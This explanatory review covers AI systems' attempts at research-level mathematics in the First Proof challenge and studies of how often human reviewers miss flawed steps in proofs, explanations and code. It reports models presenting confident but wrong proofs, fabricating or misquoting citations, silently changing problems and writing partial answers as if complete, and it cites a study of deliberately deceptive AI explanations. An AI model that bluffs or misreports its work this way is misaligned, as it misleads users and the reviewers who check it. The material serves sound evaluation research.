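Models soon improved on contest problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* mentions that in July 2025 one of the company's general-purpose reasoning models achieved a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

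Contest problems differ from those mathematicians meet in their research, so the mathematicians Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own work in *First Proof*. They had solved each one in roughly five pages or less but had not posted the answers online. Anyone could try the questions for about a week before the answers came out on 13 February 2026.

This first batch was a trial round and was not formally graded. In the organisers' preliminary tests, the best public systems struggled with many of the questions. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the systems produced confident proofs for all ten, and two held up under expert review. Outside attempts are harder to interpret. For some problems, OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, claimed two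 solutions that were still "under audit" when they wrote.

### The second batch

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that the organisers ran themselves on the next ten problems. They gave four AI systems one attempt at each problem, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to break up a problem and check the work. The problems came from ten areas of mathematics, and each had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages.

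Thirty experts refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written each one. At least two experts read each submission. They could rate it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The editors then chose a single verdict for each submission.

The line between minor and major revisions is a practical test of whether a gap can be repaired. The organisers told referees to ask for minor revisions only if they trusted a competent mathematician to fix the fault without showing them the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however badly written it was.

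| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

There were 39 submissions rather than 40 because a technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem. Momus also had technical trouble, which its developers say corrupted their run.

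Counting the best of four attempts, seven of the ten problems received a passing solution, one rated flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Of the 39 individual submissions, 17 passed, and no system produced passing solutions to more than six problems.

The referees repeatedly saw proofs that explained routine parts in meticulous detail but rushed through the hardest steps. A reader who finds the easy steps correct may well trust the hard ones too. ChatGPT's solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, was generally lucid and spent a long time on easy material. For the crucial step, it offered only one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important but unrelated works. The referees rejected the solution.

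Some systems claimed to prove more than the experts had. In one problem, each coin in a set lands heads with probability p and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. The value 0.6 fails, because with two coins of weight ½ the total reaches 0.6 only if both land heads, which has probability 0.36. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved that the condition holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that extending this to every p up to 1/3 might be about as hard as fully solving a conjecture that is almost 40 years old.

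ChatGPT claimed to cover the whole range up to 1/3. Its proof reduced the problem to two lemmas, or intermediate results, and attributed them to published works that do not contain them. A slightly weaker version of one lemma is a form of another conjecture that is still open. UCLA's system relied on a similar pair of lemmas, and the referees found a counterexample to one of them. ProofCouncil proved the inequality only for some values of p, including a family that appeared to be new, and its proof passed with minor revisions.

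Some failed proofs were not bluffs. At least four of the 19 rejected submissions were explicitly marked as incomplete. ProofCouncil's attempt at a metric geometry problem that no system solved made real progress and included a clear statement that it did not establish the main result. Momus's submission on a combinatorics problem was less consistent. It began with a statement that the solution was partial, but much of the rest was written as if the solution were complete.

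### A rejected proof, step by step

The decisive error in a long proof can be a single word. Another problem in the second batch concerns a curve that moves at random. Its two ends stay fixed at zero, and it tends to smooth itself out. Noise shakes it at every point, and it gets an extra push wherever its height is zero. A probability distribution over the curve's possible shapes is called invariant if the motion leaves it unchanged. The task was to prove or disprove that there is at most one invariant distribution. The statement is true, and the mathematicians who set the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove it.

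ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented what it called a complete proof. In outline, the argument was:

1. At least one invariant distribution exists.
2. From every starting shape, the curve spends no time in any set of shapes to which this distribution gives a probability of zero.
3. Therefore there cannot be a second invariant distribution.

The first step is correct and already known. ChatGPT described the property in the second step as the key point of the proof, and supported it by citing a published result about the process averaged over time. But that result holds for *almost every* starting shape, and ChatGPT quoted it as holding for every one. "Almost every" is a technical term that allows exceptions as long as the invariant distribution gives them a total probability of zero.

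A simpler process shows why such exceptions matter. A counter sits on one of three squares, A, B or C. From A or B, it moves to A or B with equal probability. If it starts on C, it stays there. One invariant distribution gives A and B a probability of one half each and C a probability of zero. Under this distribution, the counter never visits C from almost every starting square, because the only exception is C itself, which has probability zero. But a counter that stays on C forever gives a second invariant distribution. A result about almost every starting point therefore does not rule out a second invariant distribution, which the proof had to do.

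All three referees recommended rejection. The editors remarked that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. The proof contains no odd phrase or invented paper, so a reader would have to look up the cited result and compare its conditions with the proof's.

The claim in the second step may still be true. ProofCouncil solved the same problem by directly proving a property of the same kind. It did this with a new estimate, which was the central part of its argument, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. ChatGPT replaced the hardest part of the work with a misquoted citation. Its conclusion was still right, so a grader who compared only the final answers would have marked both solutions correct.

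### Four kinds of failure in research proofs

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the failures from First Proof's first batch into four kinds, based on comments that the mathematicians who set the questions wrote about the models' attempts.

In citation fabrication, the model invents a paper, a result or an attribution. On a question in topology, several runs cited lemmas that do not exist in the paper they named. In the second batch, Larry Guth asked for a proof of a statement about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT quoted an essentially equivalent theorem as Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's own papers and deduced the result from it, but the paper contains no such theorem.

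Premise smuggling means asserting a substantial claim, without proof or citation, as if it were background knowledge. One first-batch question concerned a random field, which assigns random values across a region of space. The question was whether adding a fixed smooth function to the field leaves the same events with probability zero, and the answer is no. A model claimed that the field has the same zero-probability events as a simpler one, the Gaussian free field, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". Adding a smooth function does leave the simpler field's zero-probability events unchanged, so the wrong answer follows from the premise. But the premise, which is what the question tests, is false in three dimensions.

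A model can also silently change the problem, as some did with the altered logic puzzles described earlier. Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution and ruled out processes whose moves are defined by the formula for that distribution. A model answered with a standard method that uses the formula in this way. In other runs, it replaced the polynomials in the question with better-known, related ones.

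The remaining kind of gap is between local and global claims. A property of every piece of a surface need not hold for the whole. For example, every short piece of a Möbius strip has two sides, but the whole strip has only one. On a question about smoothing a surface made of flat faces, a model correctly showed how to smooth it near each corner but never checked that these separate changes fit together where they overlap. Abouzaid, who set the question, considers this kind of gap especially insidious because the proof looks complete.

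Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those First Proof had tested, on three of the same questions. None was correct, and each depended on at least one claim it did not justify. The researchers could not confirm that any citation was invented, and they conclude that giving models access to the literature, a common proposal for preventing invented results, would not have fixed these proofs.

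The sample is very small, and the judgment that every proof contained such a claim comes from one manual reading. The automatic citation check was also lenient, since it accepted a reference if one author's surname matched a search result. The stronger systems in the second batch appear to fail differently. In seven of that batch's 19 rejections, the editors' summaries describe a false or irrelevant citation at a decisive point. Most of the cited works were real, so checking only that a work exists would not have caught these errors.

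Searching for stock phrases can reveal some unjustified claims. The researchers searched the eight proofs for wording such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and had a model judge whether each claim needed support. Every claim it flagged was a real fault, but the flagged claims appeared in only four of the proofs. In the other four, the model that wrote the proof had applied a real theorem or formula where it does not hold. ChatGPT's misquoted result about the random curve was a fault of this type.

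### Where referees disagreed, and what checking cost

The second-batch referees mostly disagreed by one grade. One referee rated ProofCouncil's answer to a question in computability theory essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. Even the more favourable referee thought an overview in the middle of the answer was "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description" of the argument, although the technical details did not depend on it.

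The referees debated for longer whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer to the matroid problem or ask for major revisions. The answer relied on a claim that it described as known, but one of its citations proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but agreed that proving it would take substantial work, and they spent a lot of time looking for a proof. Whether the answer had a gap or was a failed proof depended on how much of that work a reader was willing to do, and the editors decided to reject it.

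The editors' summaries don't mention any case where one referee passed a proof and another rejected it. That is reassuring, but the referees were not entirely independent, because they worked at the same two-day meeting and could ask each other questions to clarify the mathematics.

Checking the solutions took a lot of work compared with writing them. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quotes Abouzaid as saying that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". ChatGPT produced its ten solutions for $117 in total, while the organisers recruited 30 specialists to assess 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. On a problem about von Neumann algebras, one referee judged that ProofCouncil had the right approach but that an expert would need two days to perhaps a week to rewrite the proof. A referee who found no errors in UCLA's solution to a problem about lattices still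 found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because the technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. None of the solutions to a geometry problem included a diagram, although readers in that field need one to follow the constructions.

### A penalty for wrong proofs

If a wrong proof scores no worse than a blank page, a system has every reason to submit one. For its third batch, First Proof therefore introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong proof −1 and no answer 0. A system whose proof has a probability q of being correct can then expect to score

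q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

With the penalty, the expected score is above zero only if q is more than one half. Without it, the expected score is q, so even a very doubtful proof is worth submitting.

The new problems had human solutions of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that five systems attempted them between 2 and 5 October, and that thirty reviewers graded the anonymised results on 8 and 9 October. The reviewers gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the correctness scores, which run from −1 to 1. An average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. The table combines that paper's figures with the list of models in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

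| System | Underlying models | Problems correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Anthropic's Siege left some problems unanswered, while every submission from Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, contained major errors. The number of correct proofs does not reflect this difference, since a missing proof and a wrong one both add nothing to it. The difference is large for reviewers, who have to read the wrong proofs. A penalty for wrong proofs helps only if a system can estimate its own chance of being right, because a model that assigns high confidence to a false lemma will still submit the proof.

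First Proof states that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch. ProofCouncil's increase seems to count the answer that a technical fault had prevented, since referees passed six of its submissions in June. The problems, the length limit and the scoring also changed between the batches, so the rise does not measure how much the models improved. Still, each of the ten new problems was solved correctly by at least one system.

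The writing in the proofs improved less than the mathematics. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition. Missing citations and poor exposition make a wrong step harder to find, although they do not make a proof wrong.

### Errors found after release

On 6 October 2026, while the third batch was under way, OpenAI released proofs that it said solved or partly solved 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. These were less than 5 percent of the total, but this figure includes only the faults found by then. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in mathematics at this level. About 42 percent of the results came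 with a proof that a computer had checked in full, but *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such a check does not show that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

An earlier set of eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem, also contained repairable errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. These case studies present the tool's successes, so they do not show how often it misses errors or raises false alarms.

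A successful second attempt does not always mean that the first proof was nearly right. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that two experts confirmed 26 errors in a model's proofs, and that the model then produced a proof without errors in every case. The new proofs show that the model could prove the statements, but it may have done so by a different route. The experts also found that a model judge had wrongly faulted three other proofs for omitting a case that a longer human proof covered but the problem did not require.

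Repairs can also fail. In another case from the *Notes*, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture posed by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer in 2022. Another AI system reviewed the draft, and OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. Models are also lenient when they review their own work. In an experiment by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, models rejected 3 of their own 831 claims, while a separate model rejected 20 of the 206 accepted claims it was given.

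*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) warns of "proof indigestion" if AI systems start to produce proofs faster than anyone can verify them, because journals rely on volunteer experts to referee papers.

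## How often human evaluators miss the flawed step

The specialists who refereed First Proof's second batch met for two days and still had to debate whether one proof had a repairable gap or had failed. Most people who read a model's explanation know less about the subject and spend only a few minutes reading.

The miss rate measures how often these readers accept a wrong answer, but not how often they can identify the wrong step, and the two measures can differ widely. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an experiment in which Weber and Lara Alcock gave a flawed proof to 13 mathematics undergraduates. Six students (46 percent) rejected it, but only two (15 percent of the 13) had a legitimate mathematical reason.

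Figures on how often people find the wrong step are scarce, probably because they take more work to produce than figures on whether people's verdicts are correct. A computer can compare a verdict with the correct label, but someone has to read each evaluator's reasons and decide whether they identify the flaw. Some of the best evidence comes from studies of proofs that people wrote, which also give a baseline for how well people judge models' explanations.

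### Students checking other students' proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates who were taking a course on writing proofs. Each read four short arguments for the same true statement: if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Earlier students had written all four for a take-home test. One argument was a valid proof, and the other three had these faults:

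- **The odd-and-even argument** treated 3n(n + 2) + 1 as divisible by 3, although it is one more than a multiple of 3.
- **The short argument** went straight from n × n = 3x to the claim that 3 divides n, which is what it had to prove.
- **The circular argument** began by writing n = 3m, which already assumes that n is divisible by 3.

The students had no time limit. At first, they accepted the flawed arguments in 8 of 24 judgments, rejected them in 10 and were unsure in 6. By the end of the interviews, they accepted the flawed arguments in 6 of 24 judgments, a miss rate of 25 percent, and all eight students accepted the valid proof.

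Selden and Selden attribute much of the improvement to the interviewer, who was also the students' teacher. She never said which arguments were proofs, but her questions made the students look again. Their first judgments are therefore a better guide to how people read alone.

One student read the circular argument aloud and said she thought it was a proof. After several questions and half a minute of silence, she changed her mind because the argument ended by showing that m was a multiple of 3 and did not show anything about n. She found the first erroneous step, which was starting from n = 3m instead of n² = 3m, only after she had rejected the argument and the interviewer asked where m had come from.

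Another student liked the circular argument, which was easy to follow because it had skipped the hard part. She said she could "see it better than the rest".

The students mostly noticed small faults. In the odd-and-even argument, five commented on notation errors, such as n² = 9n². Only two pointed out that 3n(n + 2) + 1 gives no reason to conclude that anything is divisible by 3.

### What mathematicians do differently

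Weber gave the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians. All eight rejected the odd-and-even argument and the circular one, and six finished all four in less than ten minutes. One mathematician rejected the valid proof because its opening lines were awkward.

The short argument was harder to judge. Its missing step follows from the standard theorem that if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. The mathematicians knew the theorem but were unsure whether the student could use it without saying so. Five rejected the argument. They had all seen the gap, but this doubt gave them reservations about rejecting it.

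Knowing what a proof has to establish helped the mathematicians find faults quickly. One rejected the circular argument as soon as he read n = 3m, because it assumed the conclusion. But they did not examine every step closely. Across these arguments and some harder ones, they read 225 statements that could reasonably be questioned, and accepted 122 immediately without comment and another 19 after trying examples. One mathematician tested a statement with the number 8, although the proof concerned only numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. These shortcuts save time, and the statements the mathematicians tested were true, but they would also have accepted a false statement that held for the chosen example.

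Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 mathematicians as they judged six arguments. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three with clear mistakes, while the undergraduates did not. The groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, but the undergraduates spent 55 percent of it looking at formulas, compared with 45 percent for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also moved back and forth more between neighbouring lines, as a reader would when checking whether one line follows from another.

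The recordings cast some doubt on how mathematicians describe their own reading. Several mathematicians Weber interviewed said they first skim a proof for its structure and then check the details. In the eye-tracking study, the mathematicians had used half of their reading time, on average, before they first looked at the last line. But the proofs were short, and skimming may be more useful on long ones.

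Mathematicians do not always agree on what counts as a flaw. The 12 in the eye-tracking study split evenly on an argument about the number e, and one objected that it left its definitions unclear. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether one argument in undergraduate calculus was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

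Such disagreements seem to be less common for ordinary proofs. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but largely agreed about typical proofs. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether they were told the author was a mathematician or a student.

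A miss rate is easiest to interpret when the mistake is clear. If the gold label for a proof depends on how much detail the proof should include, an evaluator who "misses" the error may have a different standard for detail.

### Wrong explanations of factual claims

Most people who use language models are not checking proofs. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to decide whether factual claims were true. The claims came from a collection whose authors had tried to fool other people, and half were false. The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and the others also saw one of the following:

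- ten passages from Wikipedia
- an explanation by GPT-3.5, which said whether the claim was true
- both the passages and the explanation
- two explanations by the model, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false

Overall, workers who read the explanations were right 74 percent of the time, about the same as those who read the passages (73 percent), and they took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. Workers who saw only the claims were right 59 percent of the time.

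The model was wrong on 22 percent of the claims. Workers who saw its explanations misjudged 65 percent of those claims, more than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The claims were also hard to judge without an explanation. Workers who saw only the claims misjudged 51 percent of them, which suggests that the explanations added about 14 percentage points to the error rate.

The table puts these results beside the studies of proofs. For the claims, the times are averages over right and wrong explanations.

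| Material | Evaluators | Time | Miss rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three flawed student proofs | 8 undergraduates | No limit | 33% at first, 25% after questions | Accepted the valid proof: 63% at first, 100% after questions |
| Two student proofs with clear mistakes | 8 mathematicians | 5–20 minutes for four proofs | 0% | Accepted the valid proof: 88% |
| Wrong explanations of claims | 16 online workers | 1.0 minute per claim | 65% | Wrong on the same claims with no help: 51% |
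| Wrong explanations with source passages | 16 online workers | 2.7 minutes per claim | 57% | Wrong on the same claims with passages alone: 46% |

The miss rates can't be used to rank the groups of evaluators because the material differs too much and all the groups were small. The comparison within each row is more informative.

Si and colleagues also asked the workers how they had reached their decisions, which gives some evidence about whether they found the fault. Many of those who accepted a wrong explanation said that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted the model. When workers correctly rejected a wrong explanation, 40.7 percent of their decisions relied on a contradiction within it. In one example, the model rejected a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York,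 but then stated that he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York City.

Workers saw the model contradict itself, and rejected its wrong explanation for that reason, in only about one case in seven. This is a rough estimate, found by multiplying 35 percent by 40.7 percent. Most of the other correct decisions came from personal knowledge or guesses. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and if a newer model contradicted itself less often, readers of its explanations would lose their most useful clue.

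### Does the explanation itself persuade people?

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the model's explanation always came with its verdict, so workers may have followed the verdict and ignored the reasons. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, compared verdicts with and without explanations. In their study, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then called each statement true or false, and people could revise their rating. For roughly half of the participants, the system also gave a reason. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

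Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, although the two sets did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. People were less persuaded when the reasons did not support the verdict. The study measured changes in belief on a five-point scale and did not ask people to find the faulty step, so it does not give a miss rate.

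The researchers also had GPT-3 write several explanations for each statement, ranked them automatically and checked the best ones by hand. The results therefore apply to explanations chosen to work well, which are closer to those in a disinformation campaign than to a model's ordinary mistakes.

At least one gold label may also be wrong. A table of examples in the paper marks the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If the experiment used the same label, it counted people as deceived when they had learned something true. One wrong label among 28 trivia statements would not explain the overall result, and the headlines were a separate set.

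Length and references can make an explanation more persuasive without improving its reasoning. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three members of their research team evaluate answers by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward long, dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or did not work. They also disagreed widely. When they scored an answer about a travel schedule for relevance, one evaluator gave the lowest score, another the middle score and the third the highest.

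That study had only three evaluators and did not vary length in a controlled way, so it can suggest what influences people but not how strongly. Oliveira and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that longer answers increased people's trust even when they were less accurate.

### Expertise, time, sources and warnings

Expertise most clearly helps evaluators catch flawed steps when they know what a sound argument on the subject should look like. The mathematicians found the divisibility proofs easy even though they did not specialise in number theory. General carefulness seems to help less. Danry and colleagues gave participants a short test of how well they resist the first answer that comes to mind, and a high score did not necessarily protect them from deceptive explanations. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, academics who research communication technology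 still overlooked errors in answers about other subjects.

More time helps only if readers use it to check something. One student in the divisibility study spent 15 minutes on the odd-and-even argument before accepting it. The workers who checked factual claims spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones did not make them suspicious. Among workers given only the explanation, those who took longer tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.54), perhaps because they were struggling. None of these studies randomly assigned people different amounts of time, so they can't show how much extra time would help.

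Source passages let people check a claim, but adding an explanation can undo part of the benefit. On the claims that the model got wrong, workers were right 54 percent of the time with the passages alone and 43 percent with both the passages and the explanation. The workers given both read the passages, since they took slightly longer than those given only the passages. Workers given only the explanation were right 35 percent of the time, but the difference between 35 and 43 percent was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't confirm that adding the passages to the explanation helped.

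The source is also more likely to be incomplete when the model is wrong. GPT-3.5 had based its explanations on the same ten passages, which contained all the necessary evidence for 163 of the 200 claims. The model got 32 of those 163 claims wrong (20 percent) and 12 of the other 37 (32 percent). In those 12 cases, even a worker who read every passage carefully would not have found everything needed to correct the model.

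Showing workers arguments for both sides had a similar effect to showing them the passages. They were right 56 percent of the time on claims where the single explanation was wrong. But on claims where it was right, their accuracy fell from 87 to 73 percent, because the model's argument for the wrong side could also be convincing. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, one explanation gave his rank as third and the other as fifth, and readers could not tell from the two texts which was correct.

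Evaluators who are told that an answer is wrong have no reason to accept it, so a study can measure whether they find the flawed step but not how often they would have accepted the answer without being told. Warning them only that some answers may be wrong could make them reject more correct and incorrect answers alike, so a fair test would also have to count the correct answers they reject.

There is little evidence on whether telling evaluators to look for errors helps them find more. Selden and Selden asked their students to point out any faults, and the students became more accurate during the interviews, but the teacher's questions and the practice could explain the improvement just as well as the instruction. In their third round, Oliveira and colleagues asked the evaluators directly to report errors in answers to misleading questions. One question asked about changes in a UNESCO charter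 on AI education that does not exist. Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported this. Every evaluator in that round received the instruction, so it is unclear whether it helped with the other answers.

### What an approval is worth

People who rely on an evaluator usually want to know how likely an approved answer is to be right. The miss rate alone can't tell them. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer in the same symbols as the earlier approval formula (p for the share of answers that are right, r for the share of those that the evaluator approves, and m for the miss rate):

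probability that an approved answer is right = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)m)

Suppose half of 100 answers are right, and an evaluator approves 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The evaluator then approves 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so an approved answer has a two-in-three chance of being right.

An answer that an evaluator approves is much less likely to be right when the question is hard. If an evaluator is twice as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one, approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 10 percent to about 18 percent on hard questions, and from 90 percent to about 95 percent on easy ones. Approval doubles the odds in both cases. If the evaluator approves right and wrong answers equally often, approval provides no information, however confident the evaluator is.

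The share of accepted arguments that are valid depends on how many flawed ones the evaluators see. By the end of the divisibility study, the students accepted every copy of the valid proof and only a quarter of the flawed arguments. But because three of the four arguments were flawed, only 8 of their 14 acceptances (57 percent) were correct.

The model's verdicts were right 78 percent of the time (p = 0.78). Workers who read its explanations agreed with 87 percent of the right verdicts (r = 0.87) and 65 percent of the wrong ones (m = 0.65). When a worker agreed with the model, the chance that it was right therefore rose from 78 percent to about 83 percent. When a worker disagreed, the model was still right about 57 percent of the time. The workers would have scored slightly better by always agreeing with the model, but they would have caught none of its errors.

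A second evaluator can raise the chance that an approved answer is right. In the example with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the chance rises from two in three to four in five when both evaluators approve an answer, provided that they make their mistakes independently. People who trust the same fluent paragraph or the same list of references do not make independent mistakes. If the second evaluator approves exactly the same answers as the first, the chance stays at two in three.

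## Incorrect code that reviewers accept with its explanation

A reviewer can test a program by running it, which isn't possible with a proof or an argument about a text. If the program gives the wrong output for any input, it is wrong, however good its explanation sounds. But it has to work for every input it might receive, and a reviewer can only try a few.

Suppose a language model writes a function that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. A reviewer who tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024 gets the right answer each time. The function is still wrong for 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year.

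Suppose the model also wrote the comment "Checks whether a year is a leap year" above the function. Computers ignore comments when they run a program, so a false comment never causes an error. This one matches the request exactly because it describes what the function should do rather than what it does. A pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared program that other developers review before anyone adds it, usually has a written description that can be wrong in the same way. A busy reviewer may check that the description fits the request and pay less attention to whether the code fits the description.

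Many people do little more than run the code to check it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a task for which they had used an AI tool. Of these researchers, 52.8 percent mentioned running the code, 3 percent mentioned automated tests, and 2 percent mentioned a review by another person, though they may have left some checks out of their accounts. Their confidence in their checking was not reliably related to how they had checked. A program that runs without errors can still give wrong results, and researchers often don't know in advance what the right result is.

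### Judging assertions about code

An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition holds and raises an error if it doesn't. Some researchers have proposed that developers review short assertions about what a function should return instead of reading the whole function. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, could review such assertions.

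Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion that a GPT model had written about its output. Most assertions had an explanatory comment. The programmers could assume that the functions worked, and had to decide whether each assertion described its function correctly. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error for at least one correct output.

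In one example, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. When it reports a close pair, an assertion searches the list for numbers i and j that are close enough and satisfy "i != j". Because i and j are the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list, the assertion skips separate entries with the same value. If the list is 5, 5 and the threshold is 1, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion finds none and raises an error. The condition looks like a sensible way to avoid comparing a number with itself, and the mistake is easier to overlook because programmers often use i and j for positions.

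The assertion is also incomplete because it checks nothing when the function reports no close pair, so a function that missed every close pair would pass.

| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rightly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when judged rightly | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when judged wrongly | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

The miss rate was therefore 51 percent. Programmers' average confidence was about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

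The programmers accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the incorrect ones, so their approval was only weak evidence that an assertion was correct. If half of all assertions are correct, one that a programmer accepts has a 59 percent chance of being correct.

Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took about 26 seconds longer than those who accepted one. Slower reading wouldn't necessarily have caught more errors, because some of the extra time may have come after the programmer noticed the error. In a follow-up study, ten more programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an input on which it would fail, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had.

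The follow-up also suggests why some errors were easier to see. Programmers often compared the function's description with the assertion one requirement at a time, which works well when the assertion omits one. For example, one function had to check that its inputs were whole numbers, and 75 percent of programmers in the main experiment spotted an incorrect assertion that left this out.

The comparison works less well when every requirement seems to be there but one is slightly wrong. Another function returns the numbers that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its incorrect assertion included a condition that each number occurs exactly once, which seems to remove repeats but counts occurrences in the function's result, not in the first list. If the first list contains two 1s, the assertion keeps both and rejects the correct result. Only 10 percent of programmers spotted this error,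 while 92 percent recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

The figures for single functions are rough, since on average only about 14 people judged each assertion, and they don't all show the same pattern. For a function that matches parentheses, 82 percent rejected the incorrect assertion, but only 18 percent accepted the correct one. The large overall gap between correct and incorrect assertions surprised the researchers, who had designed the experiment to study comments.

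### What the comments changed

Kaufman and colleagues gave each assertion one of five treatments. For the correct assertion about the numbers that two lists share, these were:

- **Exact:** a comment with the same conditions as the assertion.
- **Over-specified:** a comment that added a condition, namely that each number appears exactly once in both lists.
- **Under-specified:** a comment that left out the condition that the result has no repeats.
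- **Incorrect:** a comment that left out some conditions and added one that the assertion does not check.
- **None:** no comment.

Programmers with comments were not significantly more accurate than those without, even when the comments were exact, although the researchers had predicted that comments would help. Exact comments made programmers slower, at about 115 seconds per assertion compared with 94 without a comment.

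One reason may be that a comment that accurately describes a wrong assertion repeats the mistake in English. To catch the mistake, a programmer still has to compare the asserted condition with what the function should do.

Under-specified comments did the most harm. Programmers were significantly less accurate with them than with exact comments (p = 0.037). They were right 54.3 percent of the time with under-specified comments and 62.7 percent with no comment, but the researchers treat this difference as anecdotal. Programmers were also significantly more confident with under-specified comments than with none (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5).

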